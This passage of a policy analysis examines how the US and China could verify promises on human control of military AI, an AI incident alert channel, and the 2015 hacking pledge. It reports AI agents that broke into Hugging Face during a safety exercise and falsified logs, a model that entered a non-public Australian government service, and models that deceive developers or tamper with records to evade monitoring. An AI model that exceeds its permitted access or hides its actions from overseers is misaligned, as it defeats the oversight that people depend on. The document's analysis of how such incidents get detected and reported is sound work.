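The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), Xi says of AI in general that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and the article does not say Trump agreed. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong journalist 張 in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

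In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration, which Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. It repeats that nuclear war must never be fought and promises talks on nuclear risks, but it mentions neither AI nor human control over launches. Russia had no part in the 2024 statement, which may explain the omission. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

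VOA noted that the written statements leave out the military understanding, so the evidence for both the promise of human involvement in military decisions and the ban on autonomy in major actions is Bessent's spoken remarks.

### What an outsider could observe

A missile looks the same in flight whether or not an officer approved its launch. Satellite images can be used to count launchers, as they were during the Cold War, but they cannot show whether a person or a program decided to fire. A software setting can determine whether a launch requires approval, and a crew could change it in seconds and change it back before an inspector arrived. An inspector with access to the code would learn how the system was set that day, and perhaps also how to defeat it. This makes the transparency–security trade-off acute, and it is hard to imagine either military agreeing to such an inspection.

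Proof that a person approved an attack would not be enough to show human control. A Sky News Arabia article on the Shenzhen understanding distinguishes taking part in a decision from controlling it. If software chooses the target and when to strike, and the officer has no time or independent information to check those choices, approval becomes a formality. People also tend to trust a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, a habit known as automation bias. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) argues that neither military can assume it is immune, and that this shared weakness gives the two countries a reason to cooperate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

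CCTV retold a CNN report from September 2026 that shows how little human "involvement" may mean. American forces on patrol were preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear material. At the last moment, an officer checked the intelligence report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The officer's check prevented the boarding, but people had been involved throughout, and those preparing the operation apparently had not known that AI was involved too.

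Several kinds of evidence could still tell a rival something about human control.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Whether official rules require a person to approve an attack | Secret exceptions, and whether anyone follows the rules in wartime |
| Training | Whether operators practise rejecting the machine's advice | How they behave under real attack |
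| Procurement | Whether the military is buying an approval step, or reaction speeds that rule one out | Which mode crews use |
| Exercises | Whether crews keep the approval step on, and how quickly they approve | Whether they are performing for foreign observers |
| System logs | The mode, and the time of each alert and approval | Whether the operator thought about it, and whether the owner edited the log |
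| Leaks | A particular failure or a secret order | How typical it is, and whether the source is reliable |

Procurement is probably the most useful of these to an outsider. If a military orders a weapon that must fire within a second of detecting a target, no person can review each shot. But an order for a slower weapon doesn't prove human control, because that weapon can still fire by itself.

A rival could learn more from authentic logs, if it could ever see them, but even these might not show whether a crew was checking its targets. A crew might approve 98% of the targets its system recommends because the system is very accurate or because the crew is approving without looking. An examiner could distinguish the two by adding 20 false targets to an exercise. A crew that checks might reject 15 of them, while a crew that approves by routine might reject one. The result would be good evidence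 of how the crew behaves, at least when it isn't under fire. But the military would have to let its rival see, or even design, a test of its air defences.

The evidence is also likely to be lopsided. American budgets, congressional hearings and press leaks reveal more than their Chinese equivalents do, so a count of publicly known lapses could make the United States look worse even if both militaries behaved identically.

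### An air-defence battery with a switch

In a hypothetical case, an air-defence battery's software tracks incoming objects and asks an operator to approve each shot. The battery's rules allow the commander to switch off the approval step in a crisis, when missiles may arrive faster than anyone can review them. One night the commander switches it off, and over the next ten minutes the battery fires at 12 objects it has classified as drones. Eleven are drones, but the twelfth is a crewed patrol aircraft from the other country.

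The 2024 nuclear clause does not cover the switch, because the battery's missiles carry conventional warheads. The American sentence about prudence might apply, but the two governments might never agree on whether the switch was prudent.

Under Bessent's first version, the answer depends on what counts as a decision. If each shot counts as a military decision, the battery made 12 such decisions without a human. If the relevant decision was to turn off the approval step, a human made it and there was no violation. The Czech site Centrum.cz asked in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether the Shenzhen understanding would require a commander to confirm each strike or whether approval of a whole operation would be enough.

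Bessent's second version depends on what counts as a "major" military action. Shooting down a drone probably doesn't, while killing the crew of a patrol aircraft could start a war. But the software misidentified the aircraft as another drone, so it would not have treated the shot as a major action.

The third version is the easiest to satisfy. It requires a human to be involved when an operation is *launched*, and the commander arguably launched this one by turning the switch.

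The meaning of Xi's phrase "under human control" depends on how Beijing defines control. According to South China Morning Post's *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring*, a 2021 Chinese position paper called for human control over AI weapons, meaning that a person could suspend their operation at any time. The battery passes this test if the commander could have switched the approval step back on. Washington has criticised the term "meaningful human control" as vague and prefers "within a responsible human chain of command". The battery passes that test too, because the commander was part of the chain. Either government could therefore defend the shooting in its own established terms, and the other could condemn it by quoting Bessent's first sentence.

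If the approval step stays on and the operator approves all 12 shots in 36 seconds, or three seconds each, the aircraft is still lost. Yet it is hard to call this a violation of any of the wordings, because a person was involved every time. If the commander instead turns the step off for the crisis and leaves it off for six months, that looks like partial defection, because the exception has become the normal practice. But neither government has said how long an exception may last.

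If the two governments made a narrower promise, that no weapon may fire at a crewed aircraft unless a person has approved that particular shot, the original incident would clearly violate it, even if by accident. The other side would still need the battery's logs, or a leak, to prove the violation.

### Whether unchecked promises are worth making

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, defended the 2024 statement to reporters in Lima, saying that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there" (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He worried about the long-term danger of two nuclear powers, both strong in AI, being unable to agree on anything in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI.

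A principle can also be useful inside a military, even without foreign inspectors. When an officer wants a new weapon to require human approval and colleagues want speed, a president's public commitment strengthens the officer's case. But someone has to pass the promise down the chain of command, which is harder when the only record of it is a television interview.

A principle may also give later negotiators something to extend. In 2025, Modern Diplomacy urged Trump and Xi to widen the nuclear principle to all military AI, and Bessent's first version comes close to that. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes starting with a narrow commitment on AI systems, one that would not require either side to share source code or classified data.

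The objection is that governments will make such promises whether or not they mean to keep humans in control, so a promise reveals little about a government's intentions. Washington gave up almost nothing in Lima, because a Biden administration memo had already prohibited using AI to get around nuclear launch procedures a month earlier, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

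Beijing's behaviour fits the objection less well. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, China declined to sign a non-binding declaration that humans should make the key decisions on nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). It agreed to a similar statement with Biden two months later, after what CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls "a year of grinding diplomacy". If agreeing had required no concession, Beijing could have done it sooner. But the concession may have had little to do with AI. China had long resisted nuclear arms talks with Washington, and a joint statement on nuclear weapons weakened that position slightly. If that was the concession, the statement is better evidence of Beijing's willingness to talk than of how it would launch a missile.

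The 2026 promise is more tempting to break. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* argued after the Lima meeting that a nuclear agreement would be far easier to reach than one on conventional autonomous weapons, because faster reactions can decide a battle and most militaries will want them. In the earlier formula, the gain from cheating is larger, while the chance of observing it remains small.

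Both militaries are pursuing that speed. Liao says China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. On 30 September, seven weeks before Shenzhen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. The command could still require human approval, so the announcement doesn't contradict the promise. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

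Each side could learn more from the other's promise if keeping it required a visible sacrifice, such as cancelling a weapon that has no approval step. A law might also help, because a government would find it harder to abandon quietly. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgment as the American military adopts AI, but Congress had not passed either by the time of the Shenzhen summit.

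There is little evidence that the 2024 statement changed anyone's behaviour, and what exists concerns diplomacy. Beijing now repeats a principle that it would not endorse in Seoul. The American ban came before the statement, and Sullivan admitted that he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward. In May 2026, 18 months after Lima, a South China Morning Post preview of the Beijing summit still described more detailed talks on the nuclear understanding as only a possibility. Either country could have tightened its launch procedures without outsiders knowing. There may also have been little behaviour to change, if Sullivan was right that nobody was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

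## The channel for AI incident alerts

The incident channel is more concrete than a principle about human control because each government is supposed to send warnings, which the other would notice. In an op-ed carried by the Slovenian newspaper Delo, policy researchers Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin called it the most tangible result of the September summit. But neither government has an easy way to learn about warnings the other decided not to send.

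### What the two governments have said

The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea of an emergency line for AI to Biden and Xi's 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, where Xi seemed serious about it. American officials revived the idea in May 2026, though one told reporters that the channel's form was "yet to be determined".

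On 20 September, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A day later, Beijing had not said whether it accepted, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm the plan on 24 September, spokesman Guo Jiakun referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？外交部回应* (2026).

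Two days later, each government announced the channel in a single sentence. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, as reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has "SI incidents" instead. Neither sentence limits the channel to national security or to serious incidents.

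Bessent added on 10 November that the channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). On this reading, each country would report what its own AI has done, rather than attacks it has suffered. A rival would find that information the most useful, and a government has the most reason to withhold it. But the words "promptly", "serious" and "its models" come from Bessent's speech and do not appear in the Chinese text.

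EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that Bessent gave no start date. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. Nobody has published a deadline either, so it is unclear how soon "promptly" is.

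By early December, neither government was known to have announced a working channel. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit promised more cooperation on AI in general, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The channel probably does not exist yet, because both governments wanted good news from Shenzhen and a working hotline would have been easy to advertise, though they could have opened one quietly.

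### Why silence is hard to interpret

A government that receives no alerts cannot tell whether the other had no serious incident to report or broke its promise by hiding one.

A government can cheat while still using the channel. It can report small incidents within the hour and withhold the one that matters, such as a model that escaped its controls by exploiting a flaw nobody has fixed. The small reports do the government little harm and build its reputation for candour. They also give both leaders a number to announce, such as "40 alerts exchanged", which sounds better than none.

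A hypothetical example shows how little an observer can learn. Suppose the other country has a 30% chance of a serious incident each year. A candid government would report it 90% of the time and a secretive one 20% of the time, and the observer initially considers the two types equally likely. The chance of a year without a serious alert is 73% under the candid government and 94% under the secretive one. After such a year, the observer should lower the estimated probability that the government is candid from 50% to about 44%. Forty alerts about minor incidents should not change that estimate if both types of government would have sent them.

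A government may also have an honest reason for secrecy. An alert that explains how an AI system broke into a network reveals to a rival which networks are open to the same attack, so the transparency–security trade-off applies to warnings as well as to inspections. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to EconoTimes that the two countries might start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. That would make alerts safer to send, but it would also make a vague alert about a serious incident easier to excuse.

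A chatbot's error nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese merchant ship in the spring, but the incident became public only when CNN reported it on 18 September, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed not to know about it. Washington may still have told Beijing, but the public learned of the incident from a leak. The Huxiu commentary suggests that the leak led to the channel, because talks opened two days later. The dates fit, but American officials had already been discussing an emergency channel in May.

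### What companies must tell their own governments

A government can only share incidents it knows about. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin make the same point and find that neither country is ready.

No American federal law or regulation requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills that might have changed this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress, according to *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* (2026), the Chinese version of Lee and Hedlin's op-ed, published in Lianhe Zaobao. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits its participants to finding and fixing safety problems, but does not require them to report those problems to a regulator. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence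 Force is working on ways to report breaches and hacks, but it has no regulatory powers.

Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California may pass a report on to Washington but doesn't have to. If it did so on day 15, an alert to Beijing would come far too late to help stop an attack in progress.

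The US government is not well equipped to find incidents by itself either. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of its main AI testing centre at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for the British equivalent, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

China has stricter rules for network failures. Under measures that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have at most one hour to report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have four. A Chinese hospital that lost its systems to an AI attack would have to tell the authorities quickly. But that duty depends on damage to a network or its data, so it might not require a laboratory to report a model that behaved alarmingly in a test without damaging anything. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers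 to report illegal content they discover, but exempt research and development that does not provide services to the public.

Beijing can still pressure companies informally. According to Lee and Hedlin, it has sent officials from its internet regulator and its economic planning agency to Chinese laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. But many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs, which limits what Beijing can learn.

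In some cases neither government would know about an incident. The developer of an open-weight model has much less idea of how people use or modify it once it is published. If an incident inside a laboratory harms nobody outside, the company might not recognise what happened, or might classify it as a routine test failure. An AI system that tampers with its own records can also prevent the company from finding out.

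### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents did this during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

OpenAI and Hugging Face were best placed to notice the intrusion. OpenAI had the agents' records, though the falsified logs may have delayed a full understanding, and Hugging Face could examine its own servers. VOA's account does not say which company noticed first or when Washington heard. No federal rule required OpenAI to tell federal officials before the story became public that month. Whether California's duty to report applied is debatable, because the agents practised deception during an exercise that OpenAI could argue was meant to provoke it. Beijing had no incident channel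 in July and presumably learned of the intrusion from the news.

A second case shows how the possible thresholds for an alert differ. In June, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Experts who spoke to VOA proposed several triggers for an alert, and Bessent's two descriptions of the channel imply two more.

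| Possible threshold | Hugging Face, July | Australian service, June |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country (Triolo) | Alert due | No alert, because the service is Australian |
| Serious physical or economic harm, such as shutting down a hospital (Chan) | Probably no alert | No alert |
| A possible threat to national security (Bessent, September) | Arguable | Arguable |
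| A serious incident involving a country's own models (Bessent, November) | Due if the break-in counts as serious | Due if the break-in counts as serious |

Only Triolo's threshold would clearly have required an alert about Hugging Face, and it lets the Australian case through. Under Chan's, the United States could have stayed silent about both cases without breaking its promise. Both of Bessent's versions leave the decision to Washington, which could easily have defended staying silent about Hugging Face, since the attacker and the victim were both American companies.

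Beijing would still have had good reasons to want a warning. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models on Hugging Face, and agents that can break into one platform might break into another. The Australian breach happened first but came to light later. If OpenAI knew about it in June, an alert then could have warned other governments about what such agents could do, a month before the larger intrusion.

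A very low threshold would also cause problems. Huxiu cites a British organisation, CLTR, that recorded 306 incidents of AI acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If all of these triggered alerts, a serious one could easily get lost, even if nobody meant to bury it.

If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company and had broken into a Chinese platform, the victim might have had to report the damage to Beijing within hours, so the Chinese government could have known sooner than Washington did. Washington would have found out only if Beijing disclosed the incident, a company announced it or someone leaked it. Better domestic reporting gives a government more information that it can either share or conceal.

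### Unanswered calls

American officials have had trouble reaching Beijing in emergencies before. The Straits Times reports that they could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island. American officials spent hours calling Chinese counterparts who did not answer, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The two militaries later set up a dedicated defence telephone link, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing still refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to the Chinese defence minister. China's defence ministry said afterwards that Washington had not created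 the right atmosphere for a conversation.

The 2023 refusal was a political decision, not a technical fault. Beijing could likewise close an AI channel to protest against, for example, a chip rule. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which suggests they still consider the existing arrangements inadequate.

But these cases are an imperfect guide to the new channel, because in each one the Americans already knew about the emergency and knew that nobody had picked up. The AI channel is supposed to carry news that only one side has. Its worst failure would be for that side not to call, and the other side would not notice.

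### Radiation as an independent check

The nearest precedent for a duty to warn is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which both the United States and China belong. Governments negotiated it within months of the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April, and the Soviet Union told other countries nothing. On 28 April, alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive contamination from outside the plant. Swedish diplomats questioned officials in Moscow, and the Soviet news agency announced the accident that evening.

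The convention covers civil and military nuclear facilities, though it leaves notification of weapons accidents voluntary. A government must notify the countries at risk "forthwith" if an accident causes, or may cause, a radioactive release across a border that could affect their radiation safety. It must give the accident's nature, time and exact location. Every member names a contact point available at any hour. The AI channel has no public equivalent of any of these terms.

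Governments have a reason to report nuclear accidents, because other countries' instruments can detect a large release whether or not anyone reports it. Even so, detection does not always lead to an admission. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe found traces of radioactive ruthenium, but no country had reported an accident. European scientists traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that Mayak was responsible. Levels outside Russia were too low to threaten health, so Russia may not have had to notify anyone even if the scientists were right.

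AI incidents leave a comparable trace only when they affect someone outside the laboratory. Hugging Face and the Australian government could examine their own systems, just as Sweden could measure its own air, but tracing an intrusion to a particular company's model is much harder than tracing a plume. A sensible agreement might make alerts voluntary for internal near misses and compulsory for incidents that cross a border, which other countries have some chance of checking.

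### A proposed structure

The think tank report *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) proposes a permanent body with a coordinating group and specialist subgroups. The body would write shared definitions of risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and consult after an incident. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives, and would cover both civilian and military matters.

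The proposal would fill most of the gaps in the September text. Shared definitions could settle the threshold, notification procedures could name the staff and set deadlines, and consultation would establish what happens after an alert. Including companies would also help address the absence of the private sector, which Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies pointed out to The Straits Times. But having company representatives at meetings would not replace a law requiring companies to report, and the two sides could not consult about an incident that one of them had hidden.

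Godek and Elmgren model the channel on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks that are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Regular meetings seem to survive ordinary friction but not a serious quarrel, which is when an incident channel would matter most.

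### Checks that would help

Test messages are the easiest way to check the channel. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline, which opened in 1963, exchanged them every hour. The AI channel could use unannounced tests at night and on holidays, with both sides recording how long a qualified person took to reply. That would show whether anyone staffs the line. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking, and regular tests could help form one. But a government can answer every test and still conceal a real incident.

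Shared definitions of incidents would make concealment harder to excuse. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that contact points, incident classes and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. According to an EconoTimes summary of his argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The two governments could start by classifying past cases together. If they agreed that the Hugging Face incident required an alert within 24 hours of the company's discovery, a later failure to report a similar incident would be a recognisable breach.

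A right to ask questions would go further. Either side could describe a suspected incident and expect an answer within, say, 48 hours. A government that wanted to hide the incident would have to lie in reply rather than say nothing, without knowing how much the other side had already found out. The side asking would sometimes have to reveal how it had learned of the incident, and might lose that source.

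Finally, the two governments could compare the channel's record each year with incidents that victims, journalists and researchers had discovered independently. Suppose these outsiders found 20 incidents that met the agreed threshold, and the channel had carried 15 of them, or 75%. If it had carried 14 of the 15 minor incidents but only one of the five serious ones, the pattern would suggest selective reporting. The comparison would probably overstate how much both governments report, because outsiders are likely to miss an incident that a government has hidden well. It would still be better evidence than a count of alerts, and either government could start making the comparison without the other's permission.

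## The 2015 promise to stop commercial hacking

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own businesses. Neither side gained a right to inspect anything, but American security firms were already tracing break-ins at their customers to hackers in China. Outsiders therefore had figures from both before and after the promise, which is rare. By one count, Chinese intrusions fell by about 90% between 2014 and 2016. In November 2018, the American attorney general said that China had not kept its commitment, which could be true even if that count was accurate.

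### The threat of sanctions

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by one of those security firms, describes how the pressure on Beijing grew. In February 2013, investigators attributed years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. In May 2014, the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first time the United States had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. Obama signed an order in April 2015 that let the government freeze the property of people behind serious cyberattacks, and by September the press was reporting that Washington was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals.

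On 16 September, nine days before the deal, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. He also told American business leaders that he was preparing measures to show Beijing that the United States was more than "mildly upset".

On 23 September Xi said that his government "does not engage in theft of commercial secrets in any form". CrowdStrike, another American security firm, quoted this denial in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* and saw it as ordinary face-saving. But because China admitted no past theft, the two governments had no agreed starting figure from which to measure a reduction.

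### What the text forbade

The White House published the terms on 25 September. Both governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

That wording still allowed hacking for national security, even on a huge scale. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported during the visit that American intelligence officials believed China was behind the theft of millions of security-clearance files, which the promise would not have covered. The promise also did not cover an employee who carried documents out of the building, or a freelance hacker whom the government did not knowingly support.

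Xi's spoken version was broader. In the English interpretation printed in the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties", and he did not mention commercial purpose. Taken literally, that would also forbid stealing the design of a fighter jet, but nobody seems to have held either country to it.

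Washington had long wanted a line between spying for the state and spying for business. CrowdStrike called the agreement China's first recognition of that line. Obama said at the news conference that the United States did not hack for commercial gain, so by its own account it was giving up nothing. In 2014, after Edward Snowden had leaked documents about American surveillance, an editorial in China's state-run Global Times said the leaks showed American "hypocrisy and arrogance". The 2015 text didn't address that complaint, because most of what Snowden revealed was spying for the state, which the agreement permitted.

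The two governments did create ways to raise complaints. Ministers would meet by the end of 2015, then twice a year, to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases. They would use a hotline for disputes over those requests, and a separate group of senior experts would discuss rules for state behaviour online. Washington could send Beijing details of a break-in and assess the response. But the investigating would be done by Chinese agencies, including the Ministry of State Security, which also runs hackers. The published terms gave American investigators no access to the suspects' computers or to the companies that might have received the stolen data.

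Obama told reporters that the question was whether words would be "followed by actions", and he kept open the threat of sanctions. He said Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of China's 1.3 billion people. Obama said he understood completely, and asked only that the Chinese government not sponsor the hacking and that it help to enforce the law against those who did it. The request was reasonable, but by accepting that Xi could not control everyone, Obama gave the Chinese government an excuse it could use if it hacked through contractors.

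### CrowdStrike's first three weeks

On 19 October, CrowdStrike published the first evidence that hacking attempts had continued. *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015) reports that the firm's software had blocked intrusions at seven American companies, five in technology and two in pharmaceuticals. The first attempt came on 26 September, the day after the announcement. Dark Reading (2015) quoted CrowdStrike's co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, who had "a high degree of confidence" that several Chinese groups were responsible, including one the firm calls Deep Panda. CrowdStrike considered these targets useful mainly for stealing trade secrets.

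The emptywheel blog post *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof of Ongoing* (2015) objected that CrowdStrike's evidence did not prove a violation. It counted 11 attempts on CrowdStrike's timeline, nine against technology companies and two against pharmaceutical companies. None had succeeded, so there was no stolen data whose use anyone could trace. The post also argued that the choice of target proves little, because governments break into technology companies to spy on dissidents or to find weaknesses in equipment, and the State Department had once listed more than 25 pharmaceutical sites as critical infrastructure.

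The objection is right about the text. CrowdStrike's stronger evidence was that the hackers had not changed their usual techniques or the servers they worked from. Hackers defying a new order to stop would probably have taken more care, so it is more likely that no order had reached them yet. Alperovitch said that some delay was "not entirely unexpected" and that he remained hopeful. Three weeks was too short to test whether a large bureaucracy would comply, and CrowdStrike could see only its own customers' networks.

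### FireEye's count

In June 2016, FireEye reported on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. Since early 2013, they had broken into 262 networks, 182 of them American. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise cannot have started it. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suspected someone had arranged it to avoid embarrassment. It credited the longer decline to Xi's military reforms, the public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure, and treated the agreement as one event among several. Kevin Mandia, who ran FireEye, also gave some credit to the threat of sanctions, according to NDTV.

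The 262 break-ins in 40 months average fewer than seven new ones a month, so a month with more than 70 must include older intrusions that were still going on. Because FireEye's chart counts "active" compromises, its line can fall either because hackers break in less often or because victims throw them out sooner. A steady five new intrusions a month would appear as 70 on the chart if each lasted 14 months, but as five if each lasted one month.

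The last months on FireEye's chart are also the least reliable, because victims often discover a break-in long after it starts. The blog emptywheel pointed out that those numbers might rise as more victims called for help. It also complained that the report did not show which kinds of target accounted for the decline. FireEye acknowledged that its view of each region depended on where it had customers.

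Some of the fall was surely real. A FireEye analyst told FCW that researchers had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but only 13 broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FireEye also told investors that its clean-up jobs had become shorter and smaller, cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, and laid off staff, according to International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. FireEye sells protection from hackers, so it had little reason to invent a decline in hacking, although a changing market was also a convenient explanation for a missed forecast.

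### Why the numbers fell

Restraint is the simplest explanation, but FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change across the groups. One group that had broken into several American organisations stopped doing so after 2014 and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan, while still using hijacked American servers, which looks like a decision to leave American victims alone. Another group kept breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States until June 2016 without changing its tools.

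Hackers may also have become harder to spot. After a report exposed one group's favourite tool in late 2014, the group developed replacements, some designed to avoid detection. In 2021, American agencies including CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, warned that Chinese state hackers were masking their work with rented servers and widely available tools, which leave few distinctive traces.

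Concealment can hardly explain the whole fall, though. Suppose FireEye detected half of all intrusions in 2014, so the 70 it saw were out of 140. If there were still 140 in 2016, when it saw only five, its detection rate must have dropped from 50% to below 4% in two years. A drop to 10% is easier to believe, and would imply 50 real intrusions. That is still a fall of 64%, but much smaller than the 93% the chart suggests.

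The third possibility is that China was reorganising its hackers. At the end of 2015, Xi moved the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force, and his anti-corruption campaign was already punishing people who used state resources for private ends. Soldiers who had been hacking companies on the side would have had good reason to stop, whatever Xi had promised Obama. Some of the work may have moved to the Ministry of State Security. Kozy (2022) told a US commission that the ministry ignores crimes contract hackers commit for profit, in exchange for the intelligence they collect. This gives the ministry plausible deniability and makes it hard to prove that the government "knowingly" supported a particular theft.

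If a reorganisation caused the lull, activity should have recovered afterwards, and it did. CrowdStrike's *An End to “Smash-and-Grab” and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* noted that Chinese groups had stepped up their activity during 2017. By 2018, FireEye was reporting that dormant groups had become active again. But a government that had kept its promise for two years and then abandoned it would have produced the same pattern. Nobody can know how many intrusions there would have been in 2016 without the agreement.

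### Who receives the stolen file

Even a perfect count of intrusions would not have settled whether China was complying, because that depended on what the hackers wanted the files for. Between August 2015 and March 2016, hackers inside an American technology company gathered files on navigation software and packed them up, probably to send them out. Navigation software can guide a missile or a delivery van. The promise allowed the theft if the files were meant for a weapons institute but forbade it if they were meant to help a Chinese manufacturer win customers. The victim's records would look the same either way, and the recipient in both cases could be a state-owned company that makes military and civilian products.

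FireEye called this a "gray area" and said such spying was difficult to classify without seeing how the data was finally used. That evidence may take years to appear. As emptywheel argued, the theft of a drug formula might become apparent only when a Chinese copy reached the market. Even then, proof might require spying inside the Chinese company, which could have obtained the formula another way.

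This ambiguity makes it easy to cheat selectively. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese hackers carried out 100 intrusions in the year before the promise, 40 of them for commercial gain, and 20 in the year after, 15 of them commercial. Total intrusions would have fallen by 80% and forbidden ones by about 63%, but China would still have broken its promise 15 times. Outsiders would see only the total, so Beijing could cite the fall as proof of good faith, and so could an American president who wanted the agreement to look successful. Alternatively, commercial theft could have ended entirely, leaving only security spying. FireEye's data cannot distinguish these two outcomes, so the case shows how a government could have cheated selectively, but not that China did.

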